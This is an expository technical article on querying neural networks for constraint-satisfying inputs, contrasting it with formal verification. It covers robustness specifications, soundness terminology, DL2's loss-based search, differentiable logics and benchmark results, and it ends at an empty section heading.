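# Querying neural networks for inputs that satisfy constraints, and how this differs from formal verification

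## Background: asking for one input and asking about every input

A query to a neural network is a request for an input that makes the network behave in a specified way. For example, someone studying a digit classifier might ask for an image that differs only slightly from a given picture of a 4 but that the classifier labels 9. Formal verification is the attempt to prove that a property holds for every input in some set, for instance that no slight change to that picture of a 4 alters its label. The two share most of their notation and much of their software. They differ in what one can conclude from a result, particularly when a program finishes without finding an input.

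### Margins and local robustness

A classifier here is a function f that takes a vector of n numbers and returns m scores, one per class. The label is the class with the highest score. For MNIST, a standard test set of handwritten digits, n is 784 (the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image) and m is 10. After training, the classifier computes the scores from the pixels with fixed arithmetic, mostly weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

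The margin measures how comfortably the correct class wins. If c is the correct class for an input x, then

margin(x) = (score of c at x) − (highest score of any other class at x).

A picture of a 7 that scores 4.1 for "7", 3.0 for "1" and less for every other digit has a margin of 1.1. A negative margin means that another digit scored higher than the correct one. A margin of zero is a tie, and papers treat ties differently. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) requires the correct score to be strictly higher, while *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) accepts a tie. The strict version is safer because the label in a tie depends on the tie-breaking rule.

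Robustness concerns the inputs near some reference input x₀. The perturbation region is the set of all x whose distance from x₀ is at most ε. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change in any one coordinate, so on pixels scaled from 0 to 1 a value of ε = 0.1 lets every pixel grow lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range, each independently of the rest. Local robustness is then the claim that

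for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, margin(x) > 0.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give essentially this definition, requiring the network's label to match the true label of x₀. Szász and colleagues instead require it to match the label the network assigns to x₀. The two definitions are equivalent when the network classifies x₀ correctly. The claim is local because it covers one picture of a 7 and its neighbours, so a network can satisfy it there and fail it around another 7 in the test set.

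### Writing the claim as a query

A query has the form "is there an x such that φ(x)?", where φ is a combination of comparisons between numbers. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give this form a precise meaning in a standard language that many tools can read. A query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all its assertions true at once, and unsatisfiable otherwise. The assertions can constrain the network's inputs, its outputs, and the values of neurons inside it. DL2, a system that searches for satisfying inputs by minimising a loss, accepts queries of the same general form.

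A robustness claim has the form "for all x, ψ(x)", which looks like a different sort of question. But to deny that every x satisfies ψ is to say that some x fails it:

not (for all x, ψ(x)) is equivalent to (there is an x such that not ψ(x)).

The right-hand side is a query, and its witnesses, the concrete inputs that satisfy it, are counterexamples to the original claim. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states the rule in terms of logic: a formula is valid, meaning true under every assignment, if and only if its negation is unsatisfiable. So to prove robustness, one can write the query for a counterexample and show that it has no witness.

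Getting the negation right takes some care. For robustness, ψ(x) is a conditional: if x lies in the perturbation region, then its margin is positive. A conditional is false exactly when its first part is true and its second part false. The input constraint therefore survives the negation unchanged, and only the output constraint flips:

is there an x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and margin(x) ≤ 0?

Flipping both would send the search outside the region, where a change of label refutes nothing.

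The margin hides a second step. Take the ten-digit classifier again, with 7 as the correct class, and write s₀ to s₉ for the scores. A positive margin means that 7 beats every rival, which is nine comparisons joined by "and":

s₇ > s₀ and s₇ > s₁ and … and s₇ > s₉.

(The list skips s₇ itself.) Negating an "and" gives an "or" of the negated parts, and the negation of s₇ > s₀ is s₀ ≥ s₇. The counterexample query therefore asks for an image in the region on which

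s₀ ≥ s₇ or s₁ ≥ s₇ or … or s₉ ≥ s₇.

A counterexample needs only one of the nine other digits to tie with or beat 7. If the person writing the query leaves the "and" in place, the query asks for an image on which 7 ties with or loses to all nine at once. An unsatisfiable answer would then prove only that 7 always beats at least one other digit, which is a very weak guarantee. This mistake is easy to make because the language supports only satisfaction queries and, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, the person writing the specification has to negate "for all" claims by hand. The annual competition for these tools follows the same convention. Under its rules, a specification describes a counterexample, and robustness is written as a disjunction over the other classes (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural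 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). One can also split the disjunction into nine separate queries, in which case the network is robust only if all nine are unsatisfiable.

Other properties fit the pattern too. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which chooses the action with the lowest score. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives one property of that system: if the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away, one's own speed is at least 1,145 and the other's is at most 60, then the score for "do nothing" must be below 1,500. The counterexample query keeps all three input conditions and asks for a score of 1,500 or more. It contains no disjunction because the property has only one comparison on the output.

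Bunel and colleagues reduce the question to a single number by adding layers to the end of the network, so that its one output is positive exactly where the property holds. For robustness, this output is the margin, and the question becomes whether its minimum over the perturbation region is above zero. The margin at any input a search tries is an upper bound on that minimum. If the bound is zero or less, the network is not robust. A bound above zero leaves the question open, however many inputs the search has tried, because proving robustness requires a positive lower bound.

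### Three answers and the evidence for each

A tool can answer a query with satisfiable, unsatisfiable or unknown. A verifier, a program able to prove that no counterexample exists, may instead report these answers as "violated", "holds" and "unknown", or as "false", "true" and "unknown". The preferred answer depends on the purpose of the query. Someone who wants an image that the network reads as a 9 hopes for a satisfiable answer. In verification, the query usually describes bad behaviour, and the aim, according to *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022), is to obtain an unsatisfiable result.

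A toy network in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shows how different the evidence for each answer is. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 1 and 2. The first neuron computes h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the next two compute ReLU(−2h) and ReLU(h), and the output is y = ReLU(−2h) + 2·ReLU(h). Suppose the query asks for an input with y ≥ 1.5. At the point (2, 1), h is 1, the next two neurons output 0 and 1, and y is 2. This point is a complete proof that the query is satisfiable, and anyone can check it by hand.

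Isac and colleagues ask for an input with y ≤ −1. Running the network on individual inputs, however many, cannot show that none exists, because the argument has to cover the whole square at once. Here the argument is short. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, and y is a sum of two ReLU outputs with positive weights, so y is never negative. For a network of useful size, nobody can spot such an argument by eye, and checking inputs one at a time is infeasible. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If each may move up or down by one brightness level, there are up to 3 to the power 3,072 images to try, a number with 1,466 digits, and most verifiers treat the inputs as continuous, which makes trying them all impossible.

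The query y ≥ 2 on the same network has exactly one witness, the corner (2, 1), because only there does x₁ − x₂ reach 1. A program that samples random points from the square would almost certainly find nothing for either y ≥ 2 or y ≤ −1, even though only y ≤ −1 is unsatisfiable. A search that follows the slope of the output would reach this corner, but only because the network is an easy one. Bunel and colleagues write that a verifier must show that no counterexample can exist, "and not simply that none could be found".

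Because the two answers come with different evidence, people check them differently. When two entrants to the 2026 competition disagreed about an instance, the organisers placed the burden of proof on the one reporting a violation. Ladner and colleagues describe how they ran the network on the submitted input to see whether it broke the property. The organisers do not yet require proofs of unsatisfiable answers, but this is a longer-term goal. A verifier can produce such a proof by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU passes its input through or outputs zero, and refuting every case. Isac and colleagues note, however, that the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that a witness is quick to check and that nobody knows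 a method that is fast on every instance.

A verifier can also return "unknown". SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered in the competition, first searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove that none exists by computing limits on the network's outputs. If the limits are too loose, it returns unknown. The region may be robust, or it may contain a counterexample that the search missed. More effort reduces the number of unknown results but doesn't eliminate them. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the competition's main track.

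### Sound and complete, for which claim?

Most arguments about what a tool's answer is worth use the terms "sound" and "complete". A tool is sound for a kind of claim if every claim of that kind in its output is true. It is complete for a kind of claim if it eventually outputs every true claim of that kind. Both definitions depend on the kind of claim, which authors usually leave unstated because it is clear within a single paper, but this causes confusion when readers compare papers.

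An ordinary adversarial search program starts near x₀ and repeatedly nudges the input in whatever direction lowers the margin. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) classify it as a falsifier, meaning a "sound but incomplete counterexample searcher". Szász and colleagues describe methods of the same type as "complete (but not sound)", so the two papers seem to contradict each other.

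Neither is. Boetius and colleagues have in mind the claim "here is a counterexample". Each one the search reports is genuine, since running the network confirms it, and the search may miss some. Szász and colleagues have in mind the claim "this region is robust", and they suppose that the program outputs it whenever the search comes up empty. On a region that really is robust, there is nothing to find, so the program always gives the right answer there. On a region with a counterexample that the search misses, it gives the wrong one. (They add a condition: the search has to run the network as deployed, since rounding can make the deployed version behave differently from the mathematical one.)

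The two descriptions match half by half. Write C for "the region contains a counterexample" and F for "the search finds one".

- If F then C. This is soundness for counterexamples. Its contrapositive, if not C then not F, is completeness for robustness when an empty search counts as a verdict of "robust".
- In some cases C is true and F is false. For a falsifier this is incompleteness. For someone who reads the empty search as a verdict, the same case is a false certificate, and so a failure of soundness.

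Nothing about the search changes between the two descriptions. What changes is whether its silence counts as an answer.

Other authors define soundness differently. Katz and colleagues follow the convention of logic solvers, where soundness covers both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) does the same, requiring genuine counterexamples and valid proofs. Bunel and colleagues call algorithms "unsound" if they can only show some false properties to be false, even though such algorithms need never give a wrong answer. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) ties soundness to the answer "holds". Some of the solvers it covers overestimate the set of outputs a network can produce, and they return "violated" when the overestimate includes forbidden outputs, even if the network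 never produces them. A "violated" answer from such a solver comes without a witness and does not establish that one exists.

| Source | "Sound" means | "Complete" means | A search that can miss counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | Satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers are both correct | One of those two answers is always reachable | Sound, incomplete |
| Boetius and colleagues | Every ceiling on the minimum is valid | The tool finds a counterexample whenever there is one | Sound, incomplete |
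| *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* | "Holds" is always correct | Never "unknown", and "violated" is always correct | Complete, unsound, if silence counts as "holds" |
| Szász and colleagues | "True" is always correct | "True" whenever the property is true | Complete, unsound, if silence counts as "true" |

At least one current tool answers "unsatisfiable" when its search finds no violation. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the perturbation region, refines the most promising points, and gives this answer when the range of outputs it has reached excludes a violation. Because that range comes only from inputs the program tried, it can be narrower than the true range but never wider. The developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of them in the main track, and Ladner and colleagues list only 2 incorrect results for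 the tool. That is a good record, but it may overstate the tool's accuracy, because under the competition's rules an "unsatisfiable" answer is counted as wrong only when another entrant produces a valid counterexample.

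## How DL2 turns a query into a loss and searches for an input

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) presents a general system for finding a witness by measuring how badly an input fails the query and changing the input to reduce that failure. The system's name is short for Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic. A user writes constraints in a small language modelled on SQL, the standard language for databases. DL2 converts them into a single number, the loss, which is zero if an input meets every constraint and positive if it doesn't. It then uses an ordinary optimiser to try to bring the loss down to zero by changing the input while the network's weights stay fixed. The same conversion can be used to train a network to obey a rule, in which case the optimiser adjusts the weights.

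### The query language

A query has up to four clauses. The `find` clause names the variables and gives their shapes, and the `where` clause states the constraint. An optional `init` clause sets starting values for the search, and an optional `return` clause names something to compute from the solution. Without a `return` clause, DL2 returns the variables themselves. Inside the `where` clause, a comma means "and", `in` limits a variable to a range, and `class` stands for the label the network assigns.

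This section's running example uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where class 9 is "truck". The query is for an image that the network labels as a truck and that differs from a given photograph of a deer by a limited amount. The difference is again the largest change in any one value, here on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Part of the query | What it asks for | What DL2 does with it |
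|---|---|---|
| `find i[32, 32, 3]` | An image i of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each | Creates 3,072 variables |
| `i in [0, 255]` | Every colour value is a legal one | Gives the range to the optimiser |
| `class(NN(i)) = 9` | The network's label is "truck" | Adds nine comparisons to the loss |
| `‖i - deer‖∞ < 25` | Every colour value changes by less than 25 | Adds one comparison per colour value |
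| `‖i - deer‖∞ > 5` | At least one colour value changes by more than 5 | Adds one comparison |

Constraints can also apply to neurons inside a network or involve several networks. One query from Fischer and colleagues searches for an image close to the deer that keeps the label "deer" while one chosen neuron outputs zero. Another uses two digit classifiers and searches for an image that the first classifies as an 8 and the second as a 9, with its top nine rows copied from a picture of a nine. A third searches over the 100 input numbers of a generator, which is a network that produces images. The generator is set to produce a 1, and a classifier must label the result a 7. The `return` clause is useful here because the user wants to see the image, not the 100 input numbers.

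### From constraints to a loss

DL2 builds the loss from the smallest parts upward. A comparison contributes the amount by which it fails:

L(t ≤ t′) = max(t − t′, 0).

If t is 7 and t′ is 5, the loss is 2. If t is 5 or less, the loss is 0. The rule for "not equal" is cruder:

L(t ≠ t′) = ξ · [t = t′].

The bracket is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 otherwise, and ξ is a positive constant. Fischer and colleagues set ξ to 1 and found that its value had little effect. DL2 rewrites the other comparisons in terms of ≤ and ≠. For example, t = t′ becomes "t ≤ t′ and t′ ≤ t", with loss |t − t′|, and t < t′ becomes "t ≤ t′ and t ≠ t′".

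Two more rules combine constraints:

L(A and B) = L(A) + L(B)

L(A or B) = L(A) · L(B)

Losses are never negative, so the sum is zero only when both parts are zero, while the product is zero when either part is.

DL2 has no separate rule for negation. A constraint's loss is 0 whether it holds by a wide margin or only just, so the loss of "not A" cannot be computed from the loss of A. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) attributes this difficulty to the range of values, because 0 means true, every positive number means false, and no simple operation swaps the two. DL2 therefore moves each "not" inward before it computes the loss, swapping "and" with "or", until it reaches the individual comparisons, where "not (t ≤ t′)" becomes "t′ < t". Users don't have to negate constraints by hand, as they do when writing specifications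 for the verification competition.

From these rules Fischer and colleagues obtain their main theorem:

L(φ) = 0 if and only if φ is satisfied.

The proof starts with the comparisons, where the claim is obvious, and extends it to constraints that combine them with "and" and "or". An input with zero loss therefore satisfies the query, up to rounding error.

For the deer query, write s₀ to s₉ for the network's ten scores, iₖ for the k-th colour value of the image and dₖ for that of the deer. Leaving aside the ξ terms, which matter only in exact ties, the loss is

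The loss is Σ over j ≠ 9 of max(sⱼ − s₉, 0) + Σ over k of max(|iₖ − dₖ| − 25, 0) + max(5 − largest |iₖ − dₖ|, 0).

Suppose the search starts at the deer photograph itself, as an `init` clause could request, and the network gives "deer" a score of 9, "horse" 4, "truck" 2 and everything else less than 2. (These numbers are invented.) Two label comparisons fail, by 7 and by 2. The image has not moved, so it also misses the minimum distance by 5, and the loss is 14. The optimiser changes the colour values in the direction that raises the truck score and lowers the deer and horse scores. Some steps later, "truck" may be ahead of all its rivals, but three colour values have moved by 27, each 2 over the limit. The loss is now 6, all from those three values. If the optimiser can bring their changes back below 25 while keeping "truck" ahead, the loss reaches zero and the search ends.

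An "or" produces a less well-behaved loss because DL2 multiplies the losses of its parts. The nine-part "or" in the robustness query for the digit 7 becomes a product of nine gaps, max(s₇ − sⱼ, 0). If every gap is 3, the product is 19,683. If every gap is 0.1, the product is a billionth, even though 7 still has the highest score. An optimiser could easily treat such a small number as zero. The adversarial queries in Fischer and colleagues' benchmark avoid this problem because each one specifies which wrong label the network should output, so the loss is a sum.

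### Where the gradient is zero

This kind of optimiser computes its next step from the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each variable. Where the gradient is zero, it gives no direction for the next step. Fischer and colleagues argue on this basis that their translation is better than that of Probabilistic Soft Logic (PSL), an older system that gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

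Their example has two variables, x₀ and x₁, both between 0 and 1, and the constraint that both equal 1. PSL translates it into

max(x₀ + x₁ − 1, 0).

This is the rule for "and" in Łukasiewicz logic, one of several fuzzy logics (logics with degrees of truth) that *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) sets out in a common notation. At the point (0.2, 0.2) the sum inside is −0.6, so the expression is 0, and it remains 0 after any small move. The gradient is (0, 0), and the search is stuck at a point that does not satisfy the constraint. DL2 translates the same constraint into

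|x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|,

which is 1.6 at that point, with gradient (−1, −1). Both variables should increase, and eight steps of 0.1 lead to the solution.

Fischer and colleagues call the PSL expression a loss, but it equals 1 at the solution, so it is a degree of truth. One would have to maximise it, or minimise 1 minus its value, as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) does for fuzzy logics in general. The objection still holds after this correction, because 1 minus a flat function is also flat. The flat part covers half of the square with two variables, and it grows with the number of conditions. For nine conditions joined by "and", as in the truck label, the Łukasiewicz value is the sum of the nine degrees of truth minus 8, or zero if that is negative, so it is zero even if every condition is 0.88 true.

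DL2's loss can be flat at a point that is not a solution. Fischer and colleagues tested the query "i < −c or i > c" for a single number i. Between −c and c, the loss is (i + c)(c − i), or c² − i², which has zero slope at i = 0. All their runs still succeeded, for values of c up to about four million, because the loss peaks at i = 0 and a slight move in either direction lowers it.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison with PSL covers only the translation from constraints to loss. The network scores used in the constraints may have their own plateaus and local minima, and no choice of rules for "and" and "or" removes them.

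### The solver

DL2 minimises the loss with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and accepts a lower and an upper limit for each variable. It is slower than plain gradient descent but more sophisticated. Fischer and colleagues could use it because a query's loss depends on one input, whereas a training loss depends on a whole batch of examples.

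DL2 handles limits on variables outside the loss because a loss with many terms is hard to minimise. In the deer query, requiring colour values to lie between 0 and 255 takes 6,144 comparisons, two for each of the 3,072 values. DL2 removes these from the loss and passes them to L-BFGS-B as limits, which the optimiser never violates. The loss is left with eleven terms, nine for the label and two for the distance.

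DL2 then rewrites the upper limit on distance. As a single term, "the largest change is below 25" has a gradient only for the colour value that has changed most. If 500 values are over the limit, the term provides a gradient for only one of them at each step. DL2 replaces the term with a separate comparison for each value, so that every value over the limit has its own gradient. This makes the loss much longer than the count of eleven suggests, but each new term is zero while its colour value stays within the limit. DL2 does not need to split the lower limit, because a single value that changes by more than 5 is enough to meet it.

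DL2 also compares the network's raw scores rather than the probabilities computed from them. Both rank the classes in the same order, but raw scores avoid numerical problems when a probability is very close to 0 or 1.

The search stops when the loss reaches zero or time runs out. If DL2 has not found a solution after a while, it restarts L-BFGS-B from new values drawn by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random sampling method. Restarting may help the search escape a local minimum.

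### What it could solve in 2019

Fischer and colleagues wrote 18 query templates and filled them in with networks, classes and images from five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet (large photographs in 1,000 classes). They ran ten instances of each template per dataset, except that two templates need a generator or a similar network and did not run on ImageNet. Each instance had a limit of 120 seconds on a machine with one consumer graphics card. The published results add up to 835 solved instances out of 880. This total slightly overstates how well the search works, because 50 of the successes come from the first template, which only runs a network on a given image.

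The failures are concentrated in a few places. The table shows four templates that all start from a given image.

| Template | What it asks for | CIFAR-10: solved, mean time | ImageNet: solved, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A legal image with a chosen label | 10 of 10, 0.3 s | 10 of 10, 8.3 s |
| 6 | The same, within a set distance of the given image | 10 of 10, 6.6 s | 1 of 10, 109.2 s |
| 11 | As template 6, with a probability above 0.8 for the new label and below 0.1 for the old one | 10 of 10, 5.6 s | 1 of 10, 109.2 s |
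| 13 | An image within a set distance that a second network labels differently from the first | 10 of 10, 7.0 s | 0 of 10, 120 s |

Templates 6 and 7 are identical except that template 6 has a distance limit. Adding the limit makes the query about twenty times slower on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet DL2 nearly always fails to solve it. Only three of the 18 templates (6, 11 and 13) have such a limit, and their ImageNet instances account for 28 of the experiment's 45 failures. DL2 solved 129 of the 130 other ImageNet instances, so the networks were not too large for it in general.

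The way DL2 handles the distance limit is a plausible cause. An ImageNet picture in this experiment has 150,528 colour values, so splitting the distance by coordinate adds 150,528 terms to the loss. These terms were perhaps avoidable, because a limit on how far each value may move from the given image is a range for that value, and L-BFGS-B could have enforced it along with the limits on legal colours. In training, Fischer and colleagues do take distance constraints out of the loss, because terms of different size led the optimiser to reduce mainly one of them. It is also possible that some of the unsolved queries have no solution, but Fischer and colleagues say they do not know.

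In a separate test, Fischer and colleagues varied the number of constraints. They searched for a change to an image of a nine that would make the network classify it as another digit, with one instance for each of the nine possible targets and 300 seconds per instance. They then required the change to increase from left to right along the first k rows of the image, from top to bottom along the first k columns, or both. Each row or column adds 27 comparisons between neighbouring pixels.

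With rows alone or columns alone, DL2 solved all nine instances even when the rule covered the full image, which takes 756 comparisons. With both, it solved all nine at k = 10 (540 comparisons), six at k = 20 (1,080) and one at k = 28 (1,512). None of these comparisons involves the network, and each is trivial on its own. The number of variables matters much less. On a toy query for numbers whose sum lies between 1,000 and 1,001, running time stayed flat up to 8,192 variables and then grew in proportion to their number.

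### CGDTest

*CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) presents a testing tool built on much the same principle. The user supplies a network, a desired label and a logical constraint. At each step the tool computes one gradient for the constraint and one for the label, then moves the input against their sum. It works on a batch of starting points and adds a little noise to help the search escape local minima. It returns the input once both the constraint and the label are satisfied, or "incomplete" if it reaches the time limit first.

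The paper describes its translation as following PSL and Łukasiewicz logic, but the rules it prints, a sum for "and" and a product for "or", are DL2's. It also presents DL2 as a method for training networks, in contrast to its own search for inputs, although DL2 does both. Its comparison leaves out DL2, so it is unclear which of the two methods searches better.

The CGDTest results show that a constraint language extends a search tool to problems that competing tools cannot accept. Each tool's score was its total running time, with every unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit, so lower is better. On ordinary adversarial examples, CGDTest scored about 18,500, slightly worse than the specialised attack AutoAttack at 17,500. On "disguised" examples, where the original label must come second, CGDTest scored 143,000 and the next best tool 606,000. Its largest lead was on "flow" examples,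 which bend an image slightly instead of recolouring it, where it scored 45,000 against 761,000. But only two other tools could accept the flow constraint, a random tester and a genetic algorithm, so that margin is weak evidence of the quality of the search.

CGDTest also entered the 2022 verification competition and finished fifth of eleven, with a score of 408 against 1,275 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. According to the CGDTest paper, it was the only incomplete tool in the competition.

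### Which logic makes a good loss?

DL2's rules are one choice among many. A differentiable logic is any translation of "and", "or" and comparisons into functions with usable gradients, and since 2019 a small literature has compared them. Most of it concerns training, but several of the properties it studies matter for queries too. Three of them apply to the rule for "and":

- Idempotence: stating the same constraint twice has no effect.
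- Associativity: the grouping of the constraints has no effect.
- Shadow-lifting: an improvement in any one part improves the whole, so every part contributes to the gradient.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no rule for conjunction can be idempotent and associative and also have a gradient that depends on every part. The minimum of two degrees of truth, for example, is idempotent and associative, but its gradient depends only on the less true part. DL2's rule is not idempotent, so writing a constraint twice doubles its weight in the loss. This changes the direction of the search even though the query means the same thing.

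| Logic | Values that count as true | "A and B" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0, on a scale from 0 upward | a + b | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gödel | 1, on a scale from 0 to 1 | min(a, b) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Łukasiewicz | 1, on a scale from 0 to 1 | max(a + b − 1, 0) | No | Yes | No |
| Product | 1, on a scale from 0 to 1 | a · b | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL (Signal Temporal Logic) | Any positive number | A smoothed minimum | Yes | No | Yes |
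| QLL (Quantitative Linear Logic) | 0 or any negative number | (1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ) | No | Yes | Yes |

Slusarz and colleagues compiled most of these entries. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, later checked such properties with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They found mistakes in the pen-and-paper proofs of *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, where the scaling of comparisons to the range from 0 to 1 had seemed too obvious to need a proof. They consider DL2 and product logic the most promising candidates for combining good gradients with a proper logical theory.

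Queries about a network consist almost entirely of comparisons between scores, pixels and neurons. According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, fuzzy logics usually have no comparisons of their own, so something else must first convert the numbers into degrees of truth. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) also found many popular fuzzy versions of "if A then B" highly unsuitable for learning by gradient, and two of them did worse than training without any rule. DL2 has no separate rule for "if A then B", but a user can write it as "not A or B".

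The most direct criticism of DL2 comes from work on QLL, the newest logic in the table. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers with each logic, then used a verifier to count the test images around which the constraint provably held. The cleanest comparison uses a constraint with no "and" or "or", which requires the score of the correct class to stay above a fixed threshold. This constraint provably held around 24% of MNIST test images for networks trained with DL2, and around 93% for networks trained with STL or QLL. The three logics treat comparisons alike except for the range of values, so the difference probably arises because DL2's loss stops at zero, while the other losses go below zero and keep rewarding a wider margin.

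On ordinary robustness, with pixel changes of up to 0.2, the figures were 46% for QLL, 10% for DL2 and 0% for STL and the fuzzy logics. Each figure is an average of five training runs, and the runs varied a great deal (the standard deviation for QLL is 23 points), but QLL scored highest on most of the constraints tested. No logic did well on a constraint about which faces of a die can be visible together, with QLL at 15% and DL2 at 3%.

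I think less of this carries over to queries than one might expect from the numbers, because a flat loss harms training for two reasons that don't apply to queries.

In the training setup used by Flinkow and colleagues, the search for violations tries to increase the constraint's loss, but DL2's loss is flat wherever the constraint already holds. A counterexample query minimises the loss of the negated constraint, which is positive in exactly those places, so the search still has a loss to reduce. Training also benefits from satisfying the constraint by a wider margin, whereas a query is finished once its constraint holds.

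Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, raise a related objection to DL2's theorem. They argue that the loss is never exactly zero in practice, and that the theorem gives no meaning to a loss of 0.3 or any reason to prefer it to 0.5. This objection is fair for training but weaker for queries, where the loss does reach exactly zero. A comparison such as t ≤ t′ has zero loss over a whole range of inputs, and the search reached zero loss in the hundreds of instances DL2 solved. An equation between two computed quantities is harder, because rounding can keep their difference from ever being exactly zero.

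QLL would need a different stopping test. With p = 5, two constraints that each hold by a margin of 0.1 combine to about +0.04, which would count as a failure even though both are true. The error shrinks as p grows, and a program could avoid it by checking the constraints directly on each candidate input.

### Query tools in 2025 and 2026

Search software rarely supports constraints on the input. *Optimization by Directional Attacks* (2025) lists six open-source programs for attacking networks, including FoolBox, CleverHans and α,β-CROWN, and reports that none supports such constraints. The paper therefore presents a workaround.

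VNN-LIB, the specification language of the verification tools, has moved closer to DL2's language. Version 1.0 allowed one network with one input and one output. Version 2.0, which Roy and colleagues define, lets a query name hidden neurons and several networks, so it can state both the deactivated-neuron query and the query about two digit classifiers. Unlike DL2, it has no `class` keyword, distance function or "not", so the user writes out the nine score comparisons and the limits on each pixel. It also has no `init` clause, since it describes a problem and leaves the method to the solver.

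Some conditions, such as "the car ahead is braking in the rain", are hard to write as formulas over pixels. *RBT4DNN* (2025) handles such requirements by giving a text description to an image generator and checking the network's output on the generated images. The images often match the description, but not always, so a failure found this way may come from an image that doesn't meet the condition. DL2's generator queries have a similar weakness, because an image generated as a "1" may not look like a 1.

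Database theorists have begun to study a broader class of queries. In *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, Grohe (2026) treats a network as a graph with weighted edges and studies what first-order logic extended with sums can express about it. According to *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026), for networks of a fixed depth this logic can express every query in the linear-arithmetic part of an established language for constraints over the real numbers. Such queries can contain "for all" as well as "there is", and the network's weights define their answers without a loss or a starting point.

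## What a found input explains about a decision

DL2 answers a query with a single input, but the person asking usually wants to learn something about the network. How much they can learn from that input depends on the claim they want to support with it.

### What one witness proves

If someone claims that the network never gives the label "truck" to an image whose colour values are all within 25 of the deer photograph's, one image that meets the limit and gets that label refutes the claim. It also proves that the two conditions are compatible, which may not have been obvious. Anyone can check the image without trusting DL2, its loss or its optimiser, by measuring the distance, running the network once and looking at the label. They should use the exact numbers the search returned, because an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, and rounding can change the label if "truck" scored only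 slightly higher than another label.

The proof covers only that image. Images labeled "truck" may be common or extremely rare near the deer photograph. The same reasoning applies to the four kinds of query in the table.

| Query | What a witness proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An image near the deer photograph with the label "truck" | The network is not robust at this distance, and these changes together are enough to change the label | Which of the changes mattered, and whether a smaller change would do |
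| An image near the photograph that keeps the label "deer" while a chosen neuron outputs zero | The network can produce the label "deer" without that neuron | What the neuron does, and whether it mattered for the photograph |
| An image that one network labels 8 and another labels 9 | The networks compute different functions, and at most one of the two labels is right | Which network is wrong, and how often they disagree |
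| An image from a generator set to produce a 1, with the label 7 | The generator can produce an image with that label | Whether the image really shows a 1, and so whether the label is a mistake |

The neuron query is the easiest to over-interpret. A witness does not identify the neurons "responsible for a prediction", although Fischer and colleagues list finding them among the questions that DL2 queries can express. Suppose a network's score for "deer" is a + b, where neuron a responds to antlers and neuron b to woodland, and the network outputs "deer" when the score exceeds 1. On the photograph, a is 2 and b is 0, so a alone produces the label. The search may still find an image with a = 0 and b = 2, which proves that a is not necessary for the label. A neuron with no connection to the score would pass the same test.

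One could measure what neuron a contributes to the photograph's label by keeping the photograph fixed, setting a to zero inside the network and recomputing the score. The query instead changes the image, which also changes the outputs of other neurons. Proving that a neuron is necessary for the label "deer" is harder still. A verifier must show that the query is unsatisfiable, meaning that no image in the region has that label while the neuron outputs zero.

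Two networks that disagree about an input can both be wrong. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) searched for realistic images to which two ImageNet classifiers gave different labels. They found images of empty wine glasses that one network labelled "goblet" and the other "red wine", although the images contained no object from any ImageNet class.

Restricting the search to a generator's images also makes it harder. On German traffic signs, DL2 searched for an image that two classifiers label differently, each with a probability above 0.6. It solved all ten instances, in about a second on average. When the image had to come from a generator, DL2 solved four of ten, even though the required probability was only 0.3.

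### Counterfactual explanations

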